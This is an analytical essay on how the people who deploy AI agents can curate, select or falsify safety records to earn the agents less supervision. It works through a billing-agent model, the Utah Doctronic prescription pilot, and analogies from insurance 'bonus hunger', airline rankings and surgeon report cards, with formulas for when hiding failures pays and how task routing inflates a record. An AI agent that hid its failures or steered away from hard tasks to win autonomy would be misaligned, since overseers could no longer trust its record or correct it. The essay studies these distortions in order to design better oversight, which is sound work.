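# Incentives to curate or manufacture a clean safety record when an AI system's autonomy depends on it

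## How a clean record comes to earn an AI system less supervision

An AI agent is a system that answers questions and also carries out tasks with software tools. An organization that deploys one often starts by having a person approve, correct or reject each plan before the agent acts on it. This review takes staff time and slows the work, so many organizations plan to drop it once the agent has a good safety record. A safety record is a count of the tasks the agent has done and the failures recorded against it. The agent then gains autonomy, meaning it may act without a person approving its plans or actions first. A threshold rule grants autonomy once the record contains enough tasks with few enough failures.

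Supervising an AI system less because it has a clean record is sensible as long as the record tracks how well the system works. But the people who gain from lighter supervision usually also choose the system's tasks, report its failures and define what a failure is. They have a reason to make the record look good, and they can often do so without improving the system.

Several proposals would reduce supervision of AI systems that demonstrate reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on agents recommends that developers relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, using performance data to decide when. It also acknowledges that regulation has not caught up with autonomy earned this way. *PegasusAI Studio*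 (2026) describes a working agent for scientific computing that still needs a person's approval for every workflow it submits. Its developers want evidence that a class of actions runs reliably without human correction before they let those actions run unattended. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it without supervision. An agent moves up when its test scores meet the next level's requirement and moves down automatically if later evidence is unfavorable.

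The most exact version comes from Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, both of whom work for the AI company Pheo. They take a window W of consecutive outputs on a single skill and compute a correction rate:

ρ(W) = (outputs in W that a person had to correct) / (all outputs in W)

The agent moves up a tier if its correction rate, ρ, is lower than it was three windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling, and a person explicitly authorizes the move. Where a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs must pass that too. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that ρ can be low because the agent is competent or because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and that ρ alone doesn't show which.

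### What a record consists of, and who controls it

For any such record, someone decides which tasks to include, which failures to log, what counts as a task or a failure, and what period to cover.

A pilot in Utah reduces physician review of an AI system in stages. The state lets a company called Doctronic use the system to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision after the fact. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

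The tasks the system handles depend partly on which patients turn up, but also on the list of permitted drugs, which Doctronic proposed, and on the rules for handing complicated cases to a human. The state learns of failures through Doctronic, which files a monthly report on how many renewals its system accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed. Doctronic must also pass on any complaint made to it and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement's benchmarks for the opening phase include how often the physician and the AI agree, but it sets no required rate, so state officials have to judge what is enough. The length of the phase is counted in patients. Fortune (2026) described it as 250 renewals per category of medication, which would mean much more checking than 250 patients in all.

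Early results show that an AI system's record can depend on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. A second physician looked at cases where the reviewer wanted more information, and the figure rises to 97% if approval by either physician counts as agreement. The published results include both figures, but if the threshold had been 95%, whether the system met it would still have depended on which figure the parties had agreed to use.

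Utah officials have noticed that the data come from the company. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck they prepared for the state's medical licensing board, lists third-party validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

### A billing agent and its threshold

Suppose a company uses an agent to propose changes to its billing system, and a reviewer reads each proposal before it takes effect. A failure is a proposal that would have billed customers wrongly. The company will end review after 1,000 tasks if the record contains at most 2 failures.

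Some of the work is easy, such as updating a price, and the agent fails on 0.1% of it. Some is hard, such as changing how the system splits a refund across two tax periods, and there it fails 2% of the time. In the normal mix, 80% of tasks are easy. Over 1,000 tasks the expected number of failures is therefore

800 × 0.001 + 200 × 0.02 = 0.8 + 4.0 = 4.8

The hard tasks are a fifth of the work and produce five-sixths of the failures.

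An agent that averages 4.8 failures will sometimes have a lucky run. The Poisson formula gives the chance of seeing exactly k events when the average is λ and the events are rare and independent: e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. Adding up the chances of 0, 1 and 2 failures gives

e^(−4.8) × (1 + 4.8 + 4.8²/2) ≈ 0.0082 × 17.32 ≈ 0.14

So with an honest record and the normal mix of work, this agent has about a 14% chance of passing, and if it fails, the reviewer stays.

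The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is a generous assumption for software. A single misunderstanding of the tax rules could spoil thirty proposals in a row. When failures cluster like this, both spotless runs and terrible ones are more common than the formula predicts for the same average failure rate.

Even an honest pass can mislead. Someone who sees 2 failures in 1,000 tasks will naturally estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, but this agent's true rate is 0.48%. The agent has only a 14% chance of passing by luck, however, so anyone who badly wants the review to end has reason not to rely on an honest test.

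### Who wants the review to end

The developer wants a product that customers can use without hiring reviewers, and a good record in one place helps to sell it in the next. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to extend the system to some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if it proves safe. Fierce Healthcare reported that they have also talked to regulators in Arizona. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates that would show outsiders how much autonomy an agent is allowed. Such a certificate would make a clean record more portable, and presumably more valuable.

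The deploying organization (in the billing case, the company that issues the invoices) saves the reviewer's time and gets its changes made sooner. Its interests are more mixed than the developer's, because it also has to refund customers and answer their complaints when a bad change gets through. These savings and costs can fall to different parts of the organization. A manager whose budget pays for the reviewer sees the savings every month, while another department may bear the cost of a billing error a year later.

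The operator, who runs or watches the agent from day to day, gains mostly relief from the tedium of constant approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user and note that an agent which consults its user only when it is stuck spares that user a great deal of mental effort on low-stakes decisions. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, argue for fewer prompts in the coding tool Cursor partly because people stop reading permission requests carefully after seeing enough of them. Their argument comes from a company that sells autonomy, but the Singapore report also treats approval fatigue as a real weakness. Some operators may have reasons to prefer more supervision, since a clean record could eliminate the job of someone who reviews the agent's plans.

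These roles can overlap. In Utah, one company builds the system, deploys it and employs the physicians who check it, and the state is the only other party to the arrangement.

### Three ways to get to two failures

The billing agent could meet the threshold because it got better. If the developer cut the failure rate on hard tasks from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of failures would fall to 1.8 and the chance of an honest pass would rise to about 73%. The threshold is meant to produce this kind of real improvement.

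An agent's recorded failure rate could also fall below the threshold through selective but truthful presentation. The record contains only real tasks and includes every failure in them, but someone chose which tasks or trial runs would count. That selection doesn't make the agent any less likely to mishandle a tax refund.

Somebody could also falsify the record by omitting failures that the rules require it to include or by entering events that did not happen. Stretching the definition of a failure falls somewhere between selection and falsification, depending on how tightly the rule is worded.

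A supervisor who sees only the final count cannot tell how a clean record came about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law can apply without dishonesty, because selection is enough to break the link between the count and the system's quality.

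Careless review can also produce a clean record. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, an agent's real autonomy is already higher than the policy allows. The billing reviewer who approves everything will also log very few failures. The company would then end its review based on a record that is clean because effectively no one was checking the agent's work.

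Neither maxim helps estimate how large the distortion is or predict when it is worthwhile, which depends on the value of autonomy and on the chance and consequences of getting caught. Both questions require data, and most of the evidence on distorted safety records comes from workplace safety, hospitals, pollution control and driverless cars. Direct evidence about general-purpose AI agents is recent and much thinner, though it documents fairly well that people supervise agents less as experience builds up.

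### Supervision that has already loosened

The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve all actions automatically. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

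Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which seems a fair reading of the two numbers together. It acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start, since anyone who reaches 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay.

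Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Supervision fell as performance improved, which is how earned autonomy should work. Across the company's wider customer traffic, however, humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are very many steps. In the billing example, though, nearly all the failures occur on the complex tasks.

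Claude Code's users relied on their own impressions, with no formal threshold. Utah has a formal threshold, but about seven months into the pilot it had not yet acted on it, and physicians were still checking every renewal in advance. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for the program's suspension. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly on the grounds that the program was already operating safely because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill decision. That is a good answer while physicians still check every renewal in advance. Once Doctronic's record is good enough for the next phase, they will see each renewal only after the system has issued it, and the state will have to rely on the record to argue that the program is safe.

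## When hiding a failure pays

Suppose the billing agent is on the last of its 1,000 tasks with 2 failures on its record, and someone on the billing team notices that a change the reviewer approved last week has overcharged some customers. If the team logs the failure, the record shows 3, and the company must rerun the test and keep its reviewer for another six months. If the team refunds the customers without logging the failure, the review ends on schedule.

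Which option is cheaper depends on four quantities. V is the value of the autonomy that the company loses by reporting, p is the chance that someone detects the concealment, F is the penalty in that case, and C is the cost of the concealment itself, including the quiet refunds. Hiding the failure pays when

V > p × F + C

Suppose the six-month delay would cost the company $1 million, the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $500,000, which is in the range of the fines that the driverless-car company Cruise paid over a misleading crash report. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × $500,000 = $50,000, so hiding the failure pays unless the concealment itself costs more than $950,000. Ignoring the cost of concealment, the penalty would have to be $10 million to cancel out the gain from hiding the failure, or $2 million if the chance of detection rose to 50%. Better detection isn't enough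 without a larger penalty, because even a company certain to be caught would gain by paying $500,000 to avoid a $1 million loss.

In practice it might not get to keep the $1 million. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI agents that submit proposals for audit, assumes that a proposer caught misreporting pays the penalty and also loses the gain. Honesty then pays when

p × (V + F) ≥ V − C

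(The paper's printed version reverses the reporting costs, which would make lies that cost more to report harder to deter than lies that cost less.) Ignoring C again, the required penalty falls to $9 million at 10% detection, and a $500,000 penalty is enough if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. These lower penalties are enough only if the failure is detected early. An auditor who finds it after the six months can't take back the time the company has saved, so the required penalty at 10% detection is $10 million again.

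C can also be negative, because reporting a failure honestly means investigating it and writing it up, and the write-up may later help a customer sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, recommends that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier.

### How far penalties can go

Nobody knows the value of p for AI agents, since successfully hidden failures don't appear in any data. *Deviant Machines* (2026) collects some evidence on how much developers miss when they look for problems in their own systems. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Outsiders would presumably do worse, since they have less access and the company would prefer the failure to stay hidden. A 10% chance of detection seems plausible.

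In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study a version of this problem in which people who cause harm can confess and pay a sanction r, or stay silent and risk a larger sanction s. They confess if r ≤ p × s, where p is the chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell repeat the economist Gary Becker's argument that fines should be as high as possible, because a high fine with rare inspections deters as well as a low fine with frequent ones and costs less to enforce. But a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. A startup with $2 million can't pay a $10 million penalty, so in the billing example it would be honest only if the chance of detection were at least 50%, however large the legal penalty is.

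Their solution is to reduce the penalty for confessing by setting r equal to p × s. Everyone who causes harm then reports it, and the authority saves the cost of finding them. An honest report could then cost the billing company at most $50,000, or about nine extra days of review. But the review is meant to protect customers from an agent that makes too many mistakes, and nine days wouldn't protect them much. An authority has less freedom to shorten a safety measure than to set a fine at whatever level encourages honesty.

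The chance of detection also varies with the lie. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers operators who insure one AI model and then run another, and gives each possible false declaration its own probability of detection. The penalty needed to deter a false declaration is essentially the gain from it divided by that probability. It is therefore much easier to deter a company from hiding a failure that annoyed 500 customers than one that nobody outside the billing team has noticed, even if either would set the company back the same six months.

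### The failure that crosses the limit

Under a threshold rule, V also depends on where in the test a failure occurs. The billing company loses its $1 million only if this failure makes the difference between passing and not passing. So if it reports everything that comes later, the expected cost of reporting a failure now is $1 million times the chance that this failure turns out to be decisive. With the agent's true rate of 4.8 failures per 1,000 tasks, the Poisson formula gives:

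| Failure | When it happens | It is decisive if | Chance | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Task 100 | exactly 2 more follow | 12% | $124,000 |
| 2nd | Task 500 | exactly 1 more follows | 22% | $218,000 |
| 3rd | Task 900 | no more follow | 62% | $619,000 |
| 3rd | Task 1,000 | always | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 4th | Any time | never, as the test is already lost | 0% | $0 |

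If the expected penalty is $50,000, the company gains by hiding any of these failures except the fourth. If it were $300,000, the company would report the first and second but still hide the third, so a regulator who checked the early part of the record would find it accurate.

Hiding failures leaves a pattern in the records when many organizations face the same threshold. Suppose 1,000 companies each test an identical billing agent. If all report honestly, about 95 will finish with 2 failures and about 152 with 3. If half of the companies that would have finished with 3 hide one, the numbers become 171 and 76. This pile-up just on the good side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side, is called bunching, and it takes many records to see.

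New York's high school exit exams are a clear example. Students needed 55 or 65 points out of 100, depending on the diploma, and teachers at their own schools graded the papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or about 6% of all tests taken. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had just missed a cutoff, and the manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools do the grading, and the manipulation disappeared.

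The exams produced a huge number of comparable scores, which AI safety records mostly lack. There are not yet thousands of organizations testing similar agents against the same limit, so bunching would be hard to detect even if it were common.

### Bonus hunger

Motor insurers have faced a version of this problem for decades. Many European insurers base a driver's premium on the number of claims made in past years, regardless of their size. A driver who dents someone's door can claim on the policy and lose the no-claims discount (the "bonus"), or pay for the repair and keep it. Actuaries call the temptation to pay "bonus hunger", and *La soif du bonus* (Lemaire, 1977) calculates how large a loss a rational driver should pay for instead of claiming.

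The insurer puts drivers into classes with different premiums. A driver who starts the year in class i and reports k claims moves to class T_k(i) at the end of it. Let v(i) be everything the driver can expect to pay from now on, starting the year in class i, with future payments discounted by a factor β per year. Then

v(i) = E(i) + β × Σ_k q_k × v(T_k(i))

where E(i) is this year's premium plus the losses the driver expects to pay privately, and q_k is the chance of reporting k claims during the year.

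Now suppose the driver has already reported m claims this year and causes an accident at time t, with the year running from 0 to 1. The driver should pay for the damage privately if it costs less than

x(i) = β^(1−t) × Σ_k q_k × [v(T_{k+m+1}(i)) − v(T_{k+m}(i))]

where q_k now covers only the rest of the year. The difference in square brackets is how much more the driver will pay in future because of one extra claim. The rule is recursive because the limit x depends on future costs v, and these depend in turn on which losses the driver will pay privately. Lemaire starts with a driver who reports everything, calculates v, uses it to calculate x, and repeats until the figures settle. As Walhin and Paris (2000) explain, the result is a separate limit for each class.

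Lemaire applied this to the system Belgium introduced in 1971. A new private motorist started in class 6 and paid 8,500 francs a year for a typical car. For an accident at the start of the year, the motorist's limit was 8,915 francs, more than the annual premium. About 72% of accidents cost less than this limit.

The Belgian system also had something like a threshold. A driver in one of the expensive classes who went four years without a claim dropped straight to class 10. A driver who had just landed in class 15 was better off paying privately for accidents costing up to 12,253 francs. The limit rose to 25,618 francs for a driver in the same class with three clean years behind them, because one more would bring the drop to class 10.

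If every driver followed the optimal policy, about 41% of accidents would go unreported in the long run, and the reported accident rate would fall from 0.21 per driver per year to 0.124. About 72% of drivers would be in the cheapest class, compared with 46% if they reported everything, even though their driving would be the same. Real drivers don't calculate this perfectly, but Lemaire cites a Swiss study that found bonus hunger reduced reported claims by up to 30%. Lemaire also had to use accident data from 1970 because bonus hunger had visibly distorted the more recent figures.

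The rule also applies to AI systems that earn autonomy in steps, such as the five levels Soei proposes for coding agents. Each level is a class, and v(i) is the expected future cost of running the agent at that level, including reviewers' time and delays. Before subtracting the expected penalty for concealment, x(i) is the largest failure the company would rather settle privately than report. In the billing example, where the third failure would cost the company $1 million and the expected penalty is $50,000, the company would do better to pay up to $950,000 in quiet refunds than to report the failure.

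A company that leaves out a failure its rules require it to log is underreporting, whereas a driver who pays for a dented door breaks no rule. The driver's money also goes to the door's owner, while the company may never repay customers who don't notice the mistake.

Small failures may also matter more in software than in car insurance. In Lemaire's data, fewer than 2% of accidents accounted for about 55% of the total cost. No driver in the model would pay for those privately, so the insurer would still hear about them. Lemaire assumes that an accident's cost is independent of how many the driver has. But in software, one misreading of a tax rule could overcharge a single customer by $3 this month and ten thousand customers next month. If the company hides the $3 mistake, it loses an early warning of the larger one.

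### Failures that nobody looks for

So far, someone has known about a failure and decided whether to report it. But if a company rewards its staff for a clean record, they may simply find fewer failures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why. In their model a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer sees only imperfect measures of the results. With two tasks, the wage is

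wage = fixed pay + α₁ × (measured result of task 1) + α₂ × (measured result of task 2)

If the cost to the worker depends only on the total attention spent, a higher α₁ draws attention away from task 2. When nobody can measure the results of task 2, α₂ is effectively zero, and the worker has no financial reason to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

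They conclude that the reward for a task should get weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one of the tasks.

The billing team is measured on getting 1,000 proposals through with few logged failures, but it finds those failures through unmeasured work, such as following up strange invoices and rereading complicated refund proposals. If the team became rushed enough to miss half of the agent's mistakes, the expected number on the record would drop from 4.8 to 2.4, and the chance of passing would rise from 14% to 57%, even though the agent would be no better and no one would have hidden anything.

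A threshold rule is almost the opposite of a fixed wage, since it attaches $1 million to one count and nothing to the work of looking for failures. How much harm this does depends on whether improving the count and looking for failures compete for the same people's time. A company that employs separate staff to look for failures avoids much of the problem, and Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into different jobs. Many reviewers would also keep checking carefully because they care about the customers.

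### The case for rewarding a good record

A serious counterargument is that lighter supervision for good performers can make them behave better. Economists developed this argument to explain why many American firms obeyed environmental rules even though regulators rarely inspected them and the fines were small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed that regulators could get more compliance from the same small fines by sorting firms into two groups.

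Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set out the model and tested it in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In their test, firms in the good group faced a 20% chance of inspection each period and a fine of 50 for a violation. In the bad group, the chance was 50% and the fine was 300. A firm caught violating in the good group moved to the bad group, and a firm found complying in the bad group had a 90% chance of moving back.

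Suppose complying costs 200 per period. The expected fine in the bad group is only 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would violate. But a firm that never complies stays in the bad group forever. If each future period is discounted by 10%, its expected costs total 1,500, compared with about 877 for a firm that complies until it returns to the good group and violates only there. The prospect of lighter inspection makes compliance worthwhile when the fine alone doesn't, an effect economists call leverage.

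This firm violates whenever it is in the good group, where it spends about 69% of its time in the long run. Still, it would never comply without the prospect of moving back to that group.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates play the firm for money. When compliance cost 200, players in the bad group violated 49% of the time if complying gave them a 10% chance of getting out after an inspection, and 37% of the time if it gave them a 90% chance. The difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the drop from 100% to 0% that the model predicted. Players in the good group violated 86% and 89% of the time in the two cases, fairly close to the predicted 100%. Field studies have also found inspection patterns that fit Harrington's model.

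Economists disagree about how general the result is. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that it depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing* explains the same puzzle differently, arguing that regulators may overlook some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

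For AI systems, I think the more important assumption in Harrington's model is that inspectors visit the firm and see for themselves whether it is complying. The firm can change what they see only by complying.

Suppose instead that the firm reports on itself and can fake a convincing report of compliance for 20 per period. Faking compliance until it gets back into the good group would then cost it about 141 in the long run, compared with 877 for actually complying. The firm would never comply, but to the regulator it would appear to keep earning its way back.

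Leverage works by rewarding the appearance of compliance, which improves behavior only if complying is the easiest way to appear compliant. When whoever benefits from a good record also controls it, a bigger reward for good performance also increases the reward for hiding failures. In Utah, the physicians who check Doctronic's renewals work for Doctronic, so its pilot is closer to a firm that reports on itself than to one that inspectors visit.

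### Pressure without an order

Staff can hide failures without an executive telling them to. The US government's monthly airline rankings show how pressure can reach the staff who can change the figures. The rankings count a flight as late only if it arrives 15 or more minutes behind schedule, so every airline has a reason to hurry flights that are about to miss that limit. Executives can't know in advance which flights those will be, so only front-line staff can act in time.

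In 1995, Continental began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month the airline finished in the top five of ten in the on-time rankings, and TWA adopted a similar program in 1996. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) found that, under the bonus program, Continental flights on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late took about 13% less time (about 47 seconds) to get from the runway to the gate than flights with short delays. They were also more likely to arrive exactly one minute earlier than predicted. TWA's flights showed a similar pattern, but the paper found no sign of it at airlines that didn't pay their staff a bonus based on the rankings.

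Three other airlines introduced bonuses in the 2000s, but paid them only for finishing first or, at some, second, out of as many as 20 airlines. Their employees almost never earned the bonuses, and Forbes and her coauthors found no gaming at these airlines. The published version of the study, *Quality Disclosure Programs and Internal Organizational Practices* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015), also reports that airlines responded to the threshold differently, in ways related to their internal practices.

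The pattern was stronger on planes whose arrival times staff seem to have recorded by hand, which suggests that some of them wrote down 14 minutes when the delay was 15. But it also appeared on planes that recorded their times automatically, so staff must have got some flights to the gate faster. Bunching alone doesn't show whether staff misreported a flight's arrival time or sped the flight up.

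People may misreport results even when they have no money to gain. In New York, teachers inflated near-miss exam scores at rates ranging from 24% at schools near the bottom of the range to almost 60% at schools near the top. Dee and colleagues found that performance pay and school accountability rules couldn't explain the inflation, and concluded that many teachers wanted to help students who had narrowly failed. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment in which people with unmet goals behaved unethically more often than people who were just trying to do their best, whether or not money was at stake. The effect was particularly strong among those who had fallen just short of their goals.

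An organization that deploys an AI agent can create the same pressure through ordinary management. It might promise a customer that review will end by June, sign a contract that pays the developer when the agent reaches the next level of autonomy, or give the billing team a target of no more than 2 failures. The operator who finds the third failure then faces a personal version of the concealment condition. The operator could lose a bonus or face an awkward meeting for reporting it, while the company would pay the $10 million penalty meant to keep it honest.

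## Choosing which tasks and trials enter the record

An operator who fears a third failure can keep the agent away from the tasks most likely to cause one. This is easier than hiding a failure, and often within the rules.

### Sending the hard work to people

Task routing means deciding which tasks go to the system and which go to people. At the billing company, requests for changes arrive in a queue, and a dispatcher on the billing team assigns each one. The dispatcher can't know beforehand which tasks the agent will get wrong, but there are good clues. A request is probably hard if it mentions refunds, or taxes in more than one country, or if a colleague has already sent it back with questions. The dispatcher gives those requests to a human engineer and the rest to the agent. The agent can also do some of the sorting if the team lets it hand over tasks it is unsure about and doesn't count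 a handover as a failure.

Suppose this cuts hard tasks from 20% of the agent's work to 2%. Over 1,000 tasks the expected number of failures is now

980 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38

and the chance of passing is

e^(−1.38) × (1 + 1.38 + 1.38²/2) ≈ 0.84

compared with 14% on the normal mix. Sorting the queue even beats eliminating three-quarters of the agent's errors on hard tasks, which would raise the chance only to 73%, and it is a lot cheaper.

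To fill the test this way, the company has to go through about 1,225 requests and send 225 of the 245 hard ones to people. This requires a dispatcher who is good at recognizing hard tasks, but one who recognizes only half of them still reduces the expected failures to 3.1 and raises the chance of passing to 40%.

Every entry in the resulting record is true, so an auditor who rechecked all 1,000 tasks would find nothing wrong. The company errs later, when it ends the review and gives the agent the full queue. The agent then makes 4.8 errors per 1,000 tasks, about three and a half times the rate in its record.

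The team can improve the agent's chances by sorting the queue only near the end of the test. If the agent has 2 failures after 900 tasks, it has a 62% chance of completing the last 100 without another failure on the normal mix, and a 90% chance if the team gives it only easy tasks. That switch lowers the share of hard tasks over the full test only from 20% to 18%, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

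Breaking the record down by difficulty has limited value, because a heavily sorted record contains just 20 hard tasks. An agent that fails 2% of hard tasks has a 67% chance of getting all 20 right, but an agent that fails 14% still has about a 5% chance. A clean run of 20 hard tasks therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate as high as 14%.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

There is little direct evidence on how often organizations select tasks or trials to make an AI agent's safety record look cleaner, but there is much more on how surgeons select patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Surgeons can't do much about how sick a patient is when they first meet, but most bypass operations are elective, so they can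 decline to operate.

If surgeons were turning sick patients away, the people they did operate on should have become healthier. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested this with Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, measuring illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. After the report cards began, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere in the country. Because patients in the two states might have been getting healthier anyway, the paper also looked at people admitted with heart attacks, since hospitals have little control over who arrives with an emergency, and found no such decline among them.

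Surgeons also operated more. An elderly heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and the whole increase was among the less sick patients. Sicker patients' outcomes got worse. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4%, and with another heart attack by 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and didn't change significantly in the other. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

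In a 1996 survey that the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Several earlier studies used New York's own clinical data and found that the report cards had greatly improved care, partly because badly rated hospitals changed how they worked. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies counted only people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall even while more of the people who needed surgery die.

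That objection seems right, but some of Dranove's results suggest that selection was limited. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as sick as before, so the decline in severity came from the other hospitals. More of the severely ill heart attack patients also ended up at teaching hospitals, which may well have been the right place for them. Angioplasty and catheterization, two other heart procedures that the report cards didn't cover, showed no clear shift toward healthier patients.

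Selection may also depend on whether the record is public. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews the research and concludes that report cards affect the choice of patients and the quality of care only when the public can see them. A billing company that used its agent's record only to find bugs would have less reason to select tasks to improve the record, and perhaps less reason to fix the agent.

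A patient whom every surgeon declines may go without an operation, but a hard billing task goes to an engineer who is probably better at it than the agent. Sorting the queue may therefore make customers safer during the test, and the harm starts only when the company relies on the result.

### How far risk adjustment helps

New York's published death rates already allowed for how sick the patients were. Statisticians call this risk adjustment. In its simplest form it compares the failures that happened with the number one would expect from an average performer given the same work:

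adjusted rate = (observed failures / expected failures) × average rate

Suppose the person judging the billing agent knows that agents of this kind usually fail on 0.1% of easy tasks and 2% of hard ones. They would expect 4.8 failures on the normal mix and 1.38 on the sorted one. Since the agent is exactly average, its ratio of observed to expected failures should be about 1 in either case, so it gains nothing by sorting the queue.

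But this works only for differences the adjuster can see. Dranove and colleagues point out that a database may record that two patients have diabetes, but their doctors know whose diabetes is worse. Similarly, suppose the agent fails on 3.8% of one half of the hard billing tasks and 0.2% of the other half, and only the billing team can tell the halves apart. The team gives the agent its full 200 hard tasks, all from the half with the 0.2% failure rate. The expected number of failures is then 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, while the evaluator still expects 4.8.

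The adjusted failure rate is a quarter of what it should be, and the agent has an 88% chance of passing the original test. The adjustment is arguably worse than none, because it adds an assurance that the agent did its fair share of hard tasks.

Even when the adjustment is right on average, two of the problems that Dranove and colleagues describe remain. First, good and bad surgeons may differ mainly in their results with sick patients, so a bad surgeon who treats only healthy ones looks much like a good one. Similarly, two billing agents might both fail on 0.1% of price updates, while one fails on 2% of refunds and the other on 10%. No adjustment to a record of price updates can separate them. Second, surgeons may fear an unlucky run of deaths more than they value a lucky run of survivals, so they avoid unpredictable patients even if the adjustment is fair. A billing team on course to pass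 its test has the same reason to avoid unpredictable tasks.

Risk adjustment also needs reliable figures for how well an average performer would do. States can get these from thousands of similar operations. An AI agent may be one of only a few doing its job, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. The evaluator might have to estimate the expected failure rate from the same record that the rate is supposed to correct.

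### When survival rates decided who could operate

A transplant center with poor results could get bad publicity and also lose its Medicare funding. In 2004, federal inspectors recommended that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set continuing standards for how many heart transplants a center performed and how many of its patients survived. CMS's *Medicare Program Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) put those recommendations into a rule for approving and re-approving transplant centers. Under the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), CMS reviewed a center's activity over the previous three years and the one-year survival of its patients and transplanted organs.

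This is close to a threshold rule for AI autonomy, except that the center risked losing something it already had. Centers could also be selective in two ways, since they decide which patients to put forward and which donated organs to accept.

In 2018 CMS proposed dropping the outcome standards for re-approval, saying they had led transplant programs to avoid certain patients and had left many organs unused. ASTS's *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019) welcomed the final rule, but ASTS is the transplant surgeons' professional society, so its support is weak evidence that the standards had these effects. CMS's decision to drop its own standards because of how centers had responded to them is stronger evidence, though it reflects the agency's judgment rather than a measurement, and the change was part of a package meant to reduce paperwork.

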